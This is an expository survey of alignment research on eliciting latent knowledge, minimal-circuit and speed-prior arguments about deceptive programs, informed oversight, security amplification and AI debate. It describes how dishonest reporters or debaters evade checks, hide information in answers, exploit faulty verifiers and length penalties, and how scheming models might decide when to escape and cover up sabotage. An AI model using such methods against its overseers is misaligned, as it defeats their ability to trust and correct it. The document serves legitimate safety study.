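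It can also become clear what people will believe before it becomes clear what is true. Suppose a thief disables the camera at minute 10 and takes the diamond at minute 50, but only if nobody can detect the theft. By minute 10 it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. On the training questions, the diamond is safe exactly when people will think it is, so this shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy, but in this robbery it leads the reporter to answer that the diamond is safe when it has been stolen.

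The next proposal penalises a reporter for working with many different predictors. A direct translator relies on details of one predictor's net and produces gibberish with most others, while the human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. But a human simulator can be made to work with only one predictor by including a description of it, randomly checking the predictor against that description before each answer, and outputting nonsense if the check fails. This adds little to the human simulator's size if the predictor has a short description, as it might if it applied the same few laws of physics to a vast number of atoms, while the direct translator could still be long. Christiano and colleagues say the example isn't quite settled, because a good predictor also has to describe the starting state of the world, including its people, and that description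 can't be short.

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. In one example, a plan has a harmless-looking feature that gives it a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the feature would expect each event only 1% of the time, so when the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%, but both together in well under 1%. Two independent events that each happened 25% of the time would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports two independent events, so a penalty on suspicious correlations favours it.

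A dishonest reporter can respond by making its answers look consistent. It starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that would arouse suspicion, and changes enough answers to remove them. To know which way to change them, it must identify where the person's model is wrong. Running the predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the person's might be good enough. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the person's model, a reporter could run that intermediate model many times and still do far less computation than a direct translator.

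Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from watertight, and think some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in every case. If the group had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train a variety of reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter would then need to be honest about a given danger, although a reporter biased towards alarming answers would make the method fail.

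### Christiano's accounting

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had worked on a case where the exploit is even easier. A good world model already includes people, so a reporter can use that part of the model instead of simulating people itself. He compared two small programs, or *heads*, that turn the world model into answers. The *intended head* translates the facts into language. The *instrumental head* looks up what the people in the world model would answer.

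In his illustration, the world model takes $N$ bits, where $N$ is about a trillion. The intended head takes 10,000 bits because it needs rules for translating the world model into language, while the instrumental head takes only 1,000. The honest system therefore takes $N+10{,}000$ bits and the dishonest one $N+1{,}000$. A preference that halves a program's probability for each additional bit favours the dishonest system by a factor of $2^{9{,}000}$.

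Christiano's idea was to make the translation rules pay for themselves. The world model has to describe how people use language, and the intended head contains much of the same information, so a system with both stores it twice. He proposed learning the system in two stages:

1. Choose both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes $N/2+11{,}000$ bits.
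2. Fill in the rest of the world model, considering only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

The heads agree only if the people in the world model use language correctly. Suppose a randomly chosen version of those people does so with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$, the same as the chance of getting the translation rules right at random. Normally it would take $N/2$ bits to pick out one version of the missing half. With only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ versions still allowed, it takes 10,000 fewer, so the total is

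$$\left(\frac N2+11{,}000\right)+\left(\frac N2-10{,}000\right)=N+1{,}000.$$

This is as many bits as the dishonest system needs, so the method only removes the dishonest system's advantage. Christiano didn't think it could do better. Training could always make the heads agree by copying the translation rules into both, which limits the saving to the number of bits those rules take. The saving may also be smaller. If random people used language correctly with probability $2^{-6{,}000}$, agreement would save only 6,000 bits and the total would be $N+5{,}000$.

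To favour honest answers, Christiano proposed labelling questions in two ways. In the simple process, a person answers the question. In the complex process, people study additional recordings, consult AI systems and work out the best answer they can. The heads must agree on a small set of questions, all of which the simple process answers correctly. The first head must also match all the labels in a larger set, which adds questions that the simple process gets wrong and the complex process corrects.

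Suppose predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits and predicting the complex one takes 2,000. The complex process is harder to predict partly because it involves other AI systems as large as the one in training. With these numbers, the possible pairs of heads compare as follows.

| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intended | simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | $N+1{,}000$ |
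| intended | complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | $N+2{,}000$ |
| intended | intended | 10,000 | 0 | $N+10{,}000$ |
| complex | simple | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 (assumed) | over $N+1{,}000$ |
| complex | complex | 2,000 | 0 | $N+2{,}000$ |
| complex | intended | 12,000 | 10,000 | $N+2{,}000$ |
| simple | any | | | doesn't match the larger set |

An honest first head now gives the lowest total. But this depends on numbers chosen for illustration, and Christiano thought several assumptions could easily fail. For example, agreement between the simple and complex heads has to save less than 1,000 bits, so it can't reveal much about people. The complex process also has to be right about every label it supplies. He suggested keeping only comparisons where one answer is clearly better.

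*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that came out of work with Christiano, describes ways for a dishonest system to use the same saving. Its second head can check for some other pattern in the training data, such as whether one part of each input predicts the rest. Allowing only world models with that pattern saves many bits, and probably also determines how people use language. An honest system can require the same pattern, but agreement between its heads then saves few additional bits, so the translation rules take more bits to specify than they save.

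One repair is to require the heads to agree on all possible inputs instead of only the training data. But people don't understand every possible input, so the heads should have to agree only where the people in the world model would understand the question. Training can then meet the requirement with a world model whose people have, in the post's phrase, "rocks for brains". These people understand nothing, so the heads never have to agree, and the saving disappears. According to the post, this is basically fatal to the repaired version unless someone finds a simple way to pick out basic factual questions without consulting the model of people.

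### Simulators with an added part

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors developed the ELK problem, offered prizes for new solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. Many of these counterexamples add a part to the human simulator so that it passes the proposed test. If the human simulator uses 1,000 units of resources and the direct translator uses 10,000, the added part can use almost 9,000 before the simulator needs as much as the translator.

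Some entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, even if the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in the other. They proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can still earn this reward by using that state as a random number to choose among the worlds a person would consider possible, so that its answers vary without revealing what happened.

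A stronger proposal rewards a reporter if its answers help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random-looking answers help little with this, but a reporter can hide information in its choice of words. Limiting it to short, standard answers removes most of this freedom, but it could still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Designers could leave out irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, there are also many relevant facts that people can't check from the footage.

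Other entrants wanted to penalise any reporter that developers could easily turn into a program for predicting people. A reporter that predicts people could avoid this penalty if scrambling were added to disguise how it works. Cryptographers think it may be possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that people can only run it, and much weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat these proposals.

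Sam Marks proposed requiring a reporter's answers to change gradually between similar situations. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone for nine attempts and then that it is safe, while the direct translator's answers barely change. But the test requires a measure of how similar two situations are. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect on the honest answer. The test then penalizes the direct translator, so the human simulator needs no extra part to get around it.

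Abram Demski proposed editing the predictor's state until the reporter changes one answer, then rerunning the rest of the computation to see whether its other answers make sense. A dishonest reporter could check one small part of the state for signs of editing. The smallest edit that changes its answer would then put a coded description of the imagined situation in that part, and the reporter could give the answers a person would give after being told about that situation.

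Another approach trains a series of gradually more complex predictors and penalises only the changes to the reporter from one predictor to the next. If the reporter starts out honest, small updates might keep it honest. However, a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of modelling the world, such as tracking moving objects instead of individual cells. Translating the new part requires a large addition to the reporter all at once, and a human simulator for that part may require a smaller one. The reporter's honesty could then depend on how the predictor stores a fact.

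The Alignment Research Center was less sure of its objection to a proposal for compressing the predictor's state so that it keeps enough information to answer people's questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. The objection is that a compressor could run the human simulator first and store only its conclusions. In its simplest form, this exploit requires listing every world a person might think possible, which could take far too long, so it isn't clear that the exploit is practical.

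### How costly can honesty be?

Most of these counterexamples assume that direct translation can take a huge amount of computation. Demski pointed out that if there is no limit on that amount, no practical training method can find a direct translator. He looked for a definition of knowledge that would set a limit, and distinguished three levels of difficulty.

At the hardest level, the predictor counts as knowing everything that anyone could infer from its internal state. If that state records how a row of dominoes is arranged, an honest reporter has to work out how they fall, even if the predictor never did. The reporter then has to report more than the predictor can reasonably be said to know, which makes the problem intractable.

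The middle level counts only knowledge that is cheap to extract. Someone with a book describing a fast sorting method can use the method, but someone with an encrypted copy can't. Demski's provisional definition considers programs that read a record of the predictor's computation, indicate whether they can decide some fact, and give the answer if they can. The predictor has *L-knowledge* of the fact in a given situation if such a program decides it there and satisfies

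$$K+\log T<L,$$

where $K$ is the program's length and $T$ its running time. With base-2 logarithms, a 1,000-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 1,020, and doubling its running time adds only 1.

This limits the computation needed to run a translator but not the computation needed to find one. It also excludes a translation that is right 95% of the time, and if $L$ is large enough, a program can qualify by recognising one situation and storing the answer. Demski conjectured but didn't prove that if a system's plans depend on some fact, the system has L-knowledge of that fact for a fairly low $L$. If he is right, a reporter that reveals all such knowledge would expose any plan that exploits a fact unknown to people.

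The easiest level requires the predictor to know that it knows a fact. Deception seems to require this too, because a system can't deliberately hide a fact without some awareness that it could reveal that fact. Focusing on such facts might also limit the work needed to find a translator, though the guarantee would be weaker. Demski had no formal definition, however.

One ELK report author replied that the effort of learning direct translation might have no upper limit and still be small compared with that of learning the predictor. If it were always 0.1% as much, it would grow without limit as the predictor grew, but learning both together would take hardly more effort than learning the predictor alone. That would make honesty feasible but no easier to learn than a human simulator of fixed size, so something else would still have to make training favor it.

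### What the 2026 theorems prove

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes part of this discussion as theorems. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, which show what causes what in an environment and mark an agent's decisions and rewards. A separate diagram represents the agent's own model of the environment. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's model. A football referee who follows a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful.

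For a capable enough agent with enough information, honest answers and correct answers are the same, because its best guess is always correct. Developers can therefore reward honesty by rewarding correct answers, as long as they can tell which answers are correct. When they can't, the agent may become an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer its evaluator would consider right. The human simulator is the case where the evaluator is a person.

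Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, but regularly misses one kind of bug. An agent trained on these labels gets the most reward by learning to miss it too. An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward however conditions change. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every such agent is an evaluation simulator in almost all environments where its answer affects only its reward. Random mistakes are less harmful because the agent can't predict them.

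Their main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then both earn the highest possible reward on the training questions, so a training method that has no other basis for choosing between them may produce the simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome.

The theorem doesn't rule out the penalties on reporters, because a method that favors small or fast programs is not indifferent. It shows why developers need something like these penalties, because rewards for correct answers can't guarantee honesty on their own. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. That removes the main reason direct translation would need a large or slow program, so in their setting simply favoring smaller or faster programs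 might be enough to select the honest agent. The counterexamples to this approach mostly concern predictors whose concepts are very different from ours.

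## Preferring the smallest or fastest program

Researchers have also considered penalising size or computation in programs other than reporters, to avoid *deceptive* ones, which have some other goal and do well in training only because that helps them pursue it later. A deceptive program passes every test that an honest one passes, but it needs the extra step of working out that it should behave well. The smallest or fastest program that passes might therefore be honest.

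### Christiano's question

In 2018, Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a goal-directed program that does well on the problem because doing so serves its own goals. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates, each computing a simple function such as "and" or "not".

He argued informally that it couldn't. Suppose a circuit uses 10,000 gates to solve the problem and another 500 to decide whether to predict well. Replacing those 500 with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions and can never decide to stop making them. The original circuit was therefore not the smallest.

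Christiano saw two difficulties. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and the two parts of the circuit might be so tangled, perhaps by cryptographic scrambling, that no efficient procedure could separate them. Such tangling would rule out a proof that gives an efficient recipe for shrinking any daemon, but other proofs might still work because, as a commenter noted, the smaller circuit only has to exist.

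Other commenters looked for tasks on which the argument fails. The simplest such tasks require modeling a goal-directed agent. A circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a game has to contain something like the opponent. If the opponent knows that later games will be different, it can imitate another agent during the training games, choosing one whose strategy will mislead the predictor later. The smallest accurate circuit then contains that agent too. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude problems with agents built into them.

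Evolution suggests a different counterexample. People want tasty food and friends, which helped them leave descendants in ancestral environments. They don't calculate how to leave the most descendants, which would take far too much computation. A minimal circuit for that task might also pursue such subgoals, even where they no longer help. Christiano's argument doesn't apply, because the circuit contains no reasoning about whether to behave well.

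### When searching is cheaper than storing

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the question at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, argued that a minimal circuit could be deceptive even if the task contains no agent. He considered a varied set of tasks, such as classifying an image using the labelled examples supplied with it. If there are only a few tasks, the smallest circuit probably stores the answers. Each new task adds more stored answers and so more gates, but a learning algorithm stays the same size. If each task adds 1,000 gates of stored answers and a learning algorithm takes a million gates, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks.

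The circuit then searches for a policy for each task and runs it, and nothing requires that policy to be small or fast. The quickest search returns whichever policy is easiest to find, which is likely to be one with a short description. Hubinger thought that many short programs are powerful optimisers with simple goals, that few of those goals match what the designer wants, and that some of these programs would do well in training in order to defect later.

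The formal part combines the tasks into one. Let $V_T(\pi)$ be the score of circuit $\pi$ on task $T$, and let $T^*$ be a task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. Then

$$V_{T^*}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_T[V_T(\pi)],$$

so the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the original tasks is also the smallest that reaches it on $T^*$. If this circuit finds and runs a deceptive policy on even one of them, $T^*$ is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

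A commenter pointed out that this proof uses no property of deception, so it would still work if "deceptive" were replaced by any other description. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general, but said that the story about search was meant to make the assumptions plausible. The argument is therefore only as strong as the claims that the smallest circuit for some natural set of tasks is a learner and that this learner sometimes goes wrong.

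Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted the first claim. He argued that people use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a direct program for it, but such a program would be faster if they could find it. If a preference for speed removes deception because it wastes computation, it should also remove search and leave a program that already contains the search's result. For several tasks, the program could identify the task and then run the best policy for it.

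Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit has to be small as well as fast, which rules out a giant lookup table. He added that some sets of tasks are too large for a table, such as finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, where something like gradient descent is probably the fastest method. Shah agreed that a table would fail there but still expected good heuristics to beat a general search. Neither could settle what the minimal circuit for a rich set of tasks looks like, and nobody has a way to find out.

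One commenter on Christiano's question found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing but saw a possible way round it. If penalising computation made the outer search safe without making it much worse, evaluators who understood why could prefer answers that a program found by the same kind of safe search. It is unclear whether this would work at every level of search.

### Four preferences that disagree

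The debate uses at least four measures of a program's size or speed. For example, two programs might compute the same function of a 20-bit input. One stores all $2^{20}$ (about a million) one-bit answers. The other repeats a short calculation 1,000 times, each time using 100 gates arranged 10 deep.

| Measure | Stored answers | Repeated calculation | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | about 1,000,000 bits | perhaps 1,000 bits | calculation |
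| Running time, one gate per step | about 20 steps to look up an answer | about 100,000 steps | stored answers |
| Circuit size (total gates) | about 1,000,000 | 100,000 | calculation |
| Circuit depth (longest chain of gates) | about 20 | 10,000 | stored answers |

Circuit size is often grouped with the speed measures, but it penalizes stored answers, as description length does, because each one takes up gates. Hubinger, who compared the four in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), considered it the most promising. Running time can't define a prior by itself, since infinitely many programs finish within any given number of steps, differing only in code they never reach. Someone therefore has to combine it with description length and choose how to weight the two. Circuit size needs no such choice, although nothing shows that the balance it sets is the right one. Hubinger later concluded that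 circuit priors don't get rid of deception.

He also gave an example in which the faster program is the wrong one. Spheres bounce around in a box, and during training they collide only with their near neighbours. A general program checks every pair for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres mix. With 1,000 spheres, the general program makes 499,500 checks per time step. If each sphere has 10 neighbours, the local program makes 5,000. Say the general program takes 1,000 bits to describe and the local one 1,200, since it has to specify which pairs to check. A simplicity prior then prefers the general program and a speed prior the local one. If each check counts as much as $\lambda$ bits, the preference switches at

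$$\lambda=\frac{200}{494{,}500}\approx0.0004.$$

More varied training, with spheres that mix, would rule out the local program. But where training has a gap, a preference for speed favors programs that exploit it.

Hubinger's other evidence is mixed. Physics supports preferring simple programs, because the equations of the standard model of particle physics fit on a page but take enormous computation to simulate. Brains seem to support preferring fast ones, since they have plenty of memory but perform sequential steps very slowly. He also cited *double descent*, in which networks just large enough to fit their training data do worse on new data than smaller or larger ones. Choosing the smallest network that fits would therefore give poor results on new data. A commenter objected that those experiments vary a network's width, which hardly changes its speed, and Hubinger noted that penalising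 depth may do little harm.

### The case for a speed preference

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post from April 2022, compares an honest program with two deceptive ones. All three can plan, and they differ in what they store:

- The honest program stores a good approximation of the training objective and pursues it.
- The simple deceptive program stores only a very simple goal of its own. On each task it has to work out again that it should do well in training, and what doing well means.
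- The fast deceptive program stores both goals, along with a test for whether training is over. It might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, on the theory that their publication would show that time had moved on.

The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so preferring either short or fast programs counts against it. The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower than the honest one, so the outcome depends on whether storing a fact takes more resources than working it out again. The post argues that storing usually takes fewer, because a search has to consider several candidates before finding the right one, but calls this intuition vague. It proposes training with a low limit on computation and raising the limit only until performance is good, in the hope that the honest program will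 be the first to fit within it.

This argument is weaker if a deceptive program can store its conclusion that it should behave well, because it then needs to do the reasoning only once and can look up the answer afterwards.

The kind of limit matters too, as Paul Colognese explained later that year in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* If the limit is 1,000 steps per task and an easy task needs 100, a program can use the other 900 for plotting. A penalty on average computation would apply to those steps too. One way to apply it is to attach outputs to a network's earlier layers and reward the network for answering early.

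Colognese defines misbehaviour to exclude anything that raises the program's score, since that would suggest the score itself was flawed. This definition leaves out ordinary loopholes. A preference for fast programs favours exploits that get a full score with little computation, so a penalty on running time can encourage cheating even though it discourages plotting that doesn't raise the score.

### Do these preferences describe real training?

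Critics object that training a neural network adjusts the numbers in a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching over programs of different lengths or speeds, so a scheming network and an honest one take equally long. Hubinger replied to one critic that the analysis is easy to adapt to programs of fixed size, but didn't give an example in that exchange when the critic asked for one. The objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of the argument, which is that computation used for scheming isn't available for the task, so scheming might lower the score.

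Joe Carlsmith estimated how much that would matter in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He lists three kinds of extra reasoning: deciding to do well in training, checking whether it is time to escape or take over, and covering up any sabotage in the meantime. For a network that can do about 10,000 steps in sequence, he supposes that deciding to do well in training takes at least 10, or 0.1% of the computation. A scheming AI could have the advantage of a simpler goal, but that advantage seems smaller. Representing a more complicated goal such as honesty might take a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%.

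By this estimate, scheming uses a thousand times as much as it saves, but the estimate compares two different resources and Carlsmith calls it hazy. A network might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task. He thinks other choices, such as when to stop training, could easily outweigh both effects.

Running time is no longer fixed for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and can write more or fewer of them. Developers often penalise length directly, and *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys many ways of doing so. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard form, in which $\ell$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) and $\gamma$ a small constant:

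$$R=\begin{cases}1-\gamma\ell & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Penalizing each token is a speed preference used in practice, but a verifier has to decide which solutions are correct. With a penalty of $\gamma=0.0001$ per token, an honest 5,000-token solution earns 0.5, while a 500-token exploit that the verifier accepts earns 0.95. Without the penalty, both would earn 1.

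Penalising wrong answers for their length as well creates another loophole. A model with a 50% chance of solving a hard problem in 8,000 tokens has an expected score of $0.5-0.8=-0.3$, so it would do better to give a wrong answer immediately and score about 0. *HMPO* (2026) describes this kind of reward hacking and therefore rewards brevity only in correct answers, which closes this loophole but not the first.

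### Does deception take more computation?

Recent experiments give some support to the claim that lying takes extra work. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth. Truthful answers took 10% fewer reasoning tokens than lies in the Gemma model, 51% fewer in GPT-OSS and 68% fewer in Qwen. Gemma also skipped written reasoning in 28% of truthful trials but 6% of lying ones. In some traces, a model identified the correct answer, ruled it out, and then chose among the others.

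But indifference took about as much reasoning as lying in two models and 29% more in Qwen. The researchers had expected it to take the least, since it requires no attention to the truth. So the extra tokens may come from interpreting an odd role or from overcoming training that favours honesty, rather than from concealment. A program that training had made deceptive might not need extra tokens for either.

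There is less evidence on unprompted deception. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple two-player games in which the players could message each other. All the models misrepresented their actions in at least some conditions, and the better reasoners tended to do so more. According to Morales and colleagues, a later analysis of four models found longer reasoning in the trials where the models misrepresented their actions. Deception can therefore take more computation and still become more common as models improve, because better models can carry out the extra reasoning.

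In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that models generally became more honest the longer they reasoned, which is the opposite of what we would expect if deception needed extra thinking. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as missing a pay rise by crediting a colleague, and asked for a recommendation either immediately or after up to 64 sentences of reasoning. Deceptive recommendations were also less stable, and flipped more often when the researchers reworded the question, sampled another answer or added noise to the network's internal activity. The models were giving advice, not hiding goals of their own, so the result is only weak evidence about scheming. It does show that a tight limit on reasoning can remove some of the computation that leads to an honest answer.

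Exploiting a loophole in a task can take less effort than solving the task, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses reasoning effort to detect such exploits. A model that exploits a faulty checker may not have to solve the problem at all, whereas a liar in the multiple-choice experiment usually had to find the right answer before avoiding it.

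## Judges with less computing power than the system they judge

A preference for small or fast programs changes what the system learns. A designer can also try to make the judge harder to fool, for example by giving it more computing power than the system. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that even such a judge can reward the wrong behaviour if it doesn't know how the system produced its answer, a problem he called *informed oversight*.

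### When a stronger judge isn't enough

Christiano uses plagiarism as an example. Suppose a system has read a million books and has to write an original story. A judge can tell whether the story is good. But the system can copy a story with one lookup, while the judge has to compare the story with all million books to find out whether it is original.

He also put the problem in terms of an *oracle*, a black box that programs can query but can't look inside. In one version with exact numbers, a question $x$ has $n$ bits, an answer $y$ has $10n$ bits, and the oracle offers two functions:

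- $C(x,y)$ accepts a random one in $2^n$ of the possible answers.
- $L(x,s)$ plays the part of the library. For each seed $s$ of $8n$ bits, it returns a random answer that $C$ accepts.

The designer wants the system to find an accepted answer by its own search, without using the library.

| Task | Queries when $x$ has 40 bits |
|---|---|
| Find an accepted answer by searching | about $2^{40}$ (a trillion) |
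| Copy an accepted answer from the library | 1 |
| Check that $C$ accepts the answer | 1 |
| Find out whether the answer came from the library | up to $2^{320}$ |

The natural check accepts both kinds of answer, so the system has no reason to search. To detect copying, the judge has to try seeds until one of them returns the same answer. A match would be strong evidence of copying, because the library holds at most $2^{320}$ of the roughly $2^{360}$ accepted answers, and an honest search would find an answer in the library only about once in a trillion times. But even a judge that can make $2^{80}$ queries, a trillion times as many as the honest search takes, would find the seed of a copied answer with a probability of only about $2^{-240}$. A judge far stronger than the system can therefore keep rewarding copying, which takes less computation than an honest search.

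A judge that can see the system's queries can detect copying much more easily, because a single call to $L$ reveals it. For a neural network, seeing the queries would mean understanding its internal computation, and a program trained to report on that computation may be a human simulator.

A judge could also check rarely and punish heavily, as Saunders proposes in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. This requires a set of possible hints that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment. In the plagiarism example, each book is a possible hint. A judge who compares the story with one random book catches a copy one time in a million, so the penalty has to be more than a million times what the system gains by copying. In the oracle model, it has to be more than $2^{320}$ times the gain. The proposal also requires the system to understand the new rewards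 correctly in advance, because a system that learns only by trial and error would almost never experience such a penalty.

### Security amplification

A judge can also have weak points, such as approving a bad answer because of an odd phrase or a misleading argument. A system that optimises for approval will tend to find these weak points, and a new judge that learns by imitating the old one will inherit them. *Security amplification* tries to make them harder to reach without first identifying them. It measures a judge's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the judge behave badly.

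The main proposal, *meta-execution*, divides each decision among many copies of the judge so that no copy sees the whole input. Suppose the judge fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". One copy learns only that the input is a sentence with a certain list of words, while other copies each hold one word and answer questions about it. Together they can work out what the sentence means without any copy reading the phrase. An attacker now has to create a situation in which the copies will probably write the phrase to each other. This should be harder than sending the phrase, because the copies choose their wording partly at random.

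This arrangement is slow, so the designer trains a faster judge to imitate it, makes copies of the new judge and repeats the process. Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If the first judge takes 1,000 attempts to fool, ten rounds that each double that number raise it to about a million, while ten rounds that each add 1,000 raise it only to 11,000. The first judge also has to be fairly secure, because if random inputs often make it fail, the copies will keep setting off failures in one another.

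An obstruction would be any type of weak point that doesn't become much harder to exploit after a round. One candidate is an argument that wrongly convinces the judge, and still does so when the judge reviews an outline of its own reasoning and then reviews that review. If such an argument exists, fooling the judge will never be harder than finding that argument, however many rounds there are. But nobody has a plausible example, and an argument that still convinces the judge after every review might be a good one.

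A more basic doubt was whether copies that see only fragments can make good decisions at all, and it has since become clear that meta-execution is not enough on its own. Even a successful method would remove only the original judge's weak points. Training can add new ones, and training each new judge to imitate the group of copies already requires informed oversight.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second AI system to help the judge. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and each earns its reward by winning. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every step of its argument while an opponent only has to expose one false step.

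Suppose one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, a call to a code library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

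The original proposal included a proof that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes, and includes everything in NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of $s$ gates can compute the answer, a judge has to inspect at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits of a suitable debate. For a circuit with a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

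There is some evidence that current models are less persuasive when they lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs. But arguing against those beliefs could lead them to make more elaborate and better arguments, so the advantage of arguing honestly isn't clear.

### Obfuscated arguments

The 2018 proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the false step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that dishonest debaters could build long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, but neither side could locate the error.

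Their simplest example uses the unfactored number RSA-2048. A fast test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factors, by choosing some number $X$ and making two subclaims, that no factor lies below $X$ and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but can't tell which without information about the factors. Reliably identifying a false subclaim at every step would amount to factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again. After about a thousand splits, the chance that the guesses have led to a factor is below one in $2^{1000}$.

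So the dishonest debater can lie with almost no effort, and refuting the lie takes more computation than either debater has. The honest debater could offer a proof that the primality test works, but the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must also contain an error somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps of either argument will almost certainly find them correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why errors in a short proof are easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They found no comparable way to expose the physics arguments. In their method for constructing such arguments, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process. If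 the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a substantial falsehood, but the debater doesn't know which subclaim is false.

Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two, each with around 30 steps even though less than half the argument was expanded. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater. If each of 60 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 55%.

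A 2024 protocol called *doubly-efficient debate* avoids the need to guess where to look by having every step written out. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a short computation for an AI can correspond to an argument far too long to produce in a form people can judge. If the argument's length grows as the square of the computation, a million-step computation becomes a trillion-step argument.

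Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough for random checking to find a single error, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many errors. Later protocols mostly build on robustness.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, researchers proposed a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version. A *prover* answers the question and splits its argument into $q$ subclaims. An *estimator* assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and splits it further. After $d$ rounds, the remaining subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge.

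The rounds count down from $k=d$ to $k=0$. In each, the prover states whether the estimator's probability $\hat p_k$ for the current claim is too low ($a_k=1$), about right ($a_k=0$) or too high ($a_k=-1$). It then receives

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(v_k-\hat p_k),$$

and the estimator receives the negative of this amount. Here $v_k$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Until the last round, the protocol finds $v_k$ by drawing answers to the new subclaims from the estimator's own probabilities and combining them. In the last round, a person decides. So the prover earns a reward by predicting the direction of an error, either between two successive estimates or between the final estimate and the person's judgement. It also receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. The number $\rho$ describes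 how sensitive the argument is to errors, and it makes later rounds count for more.

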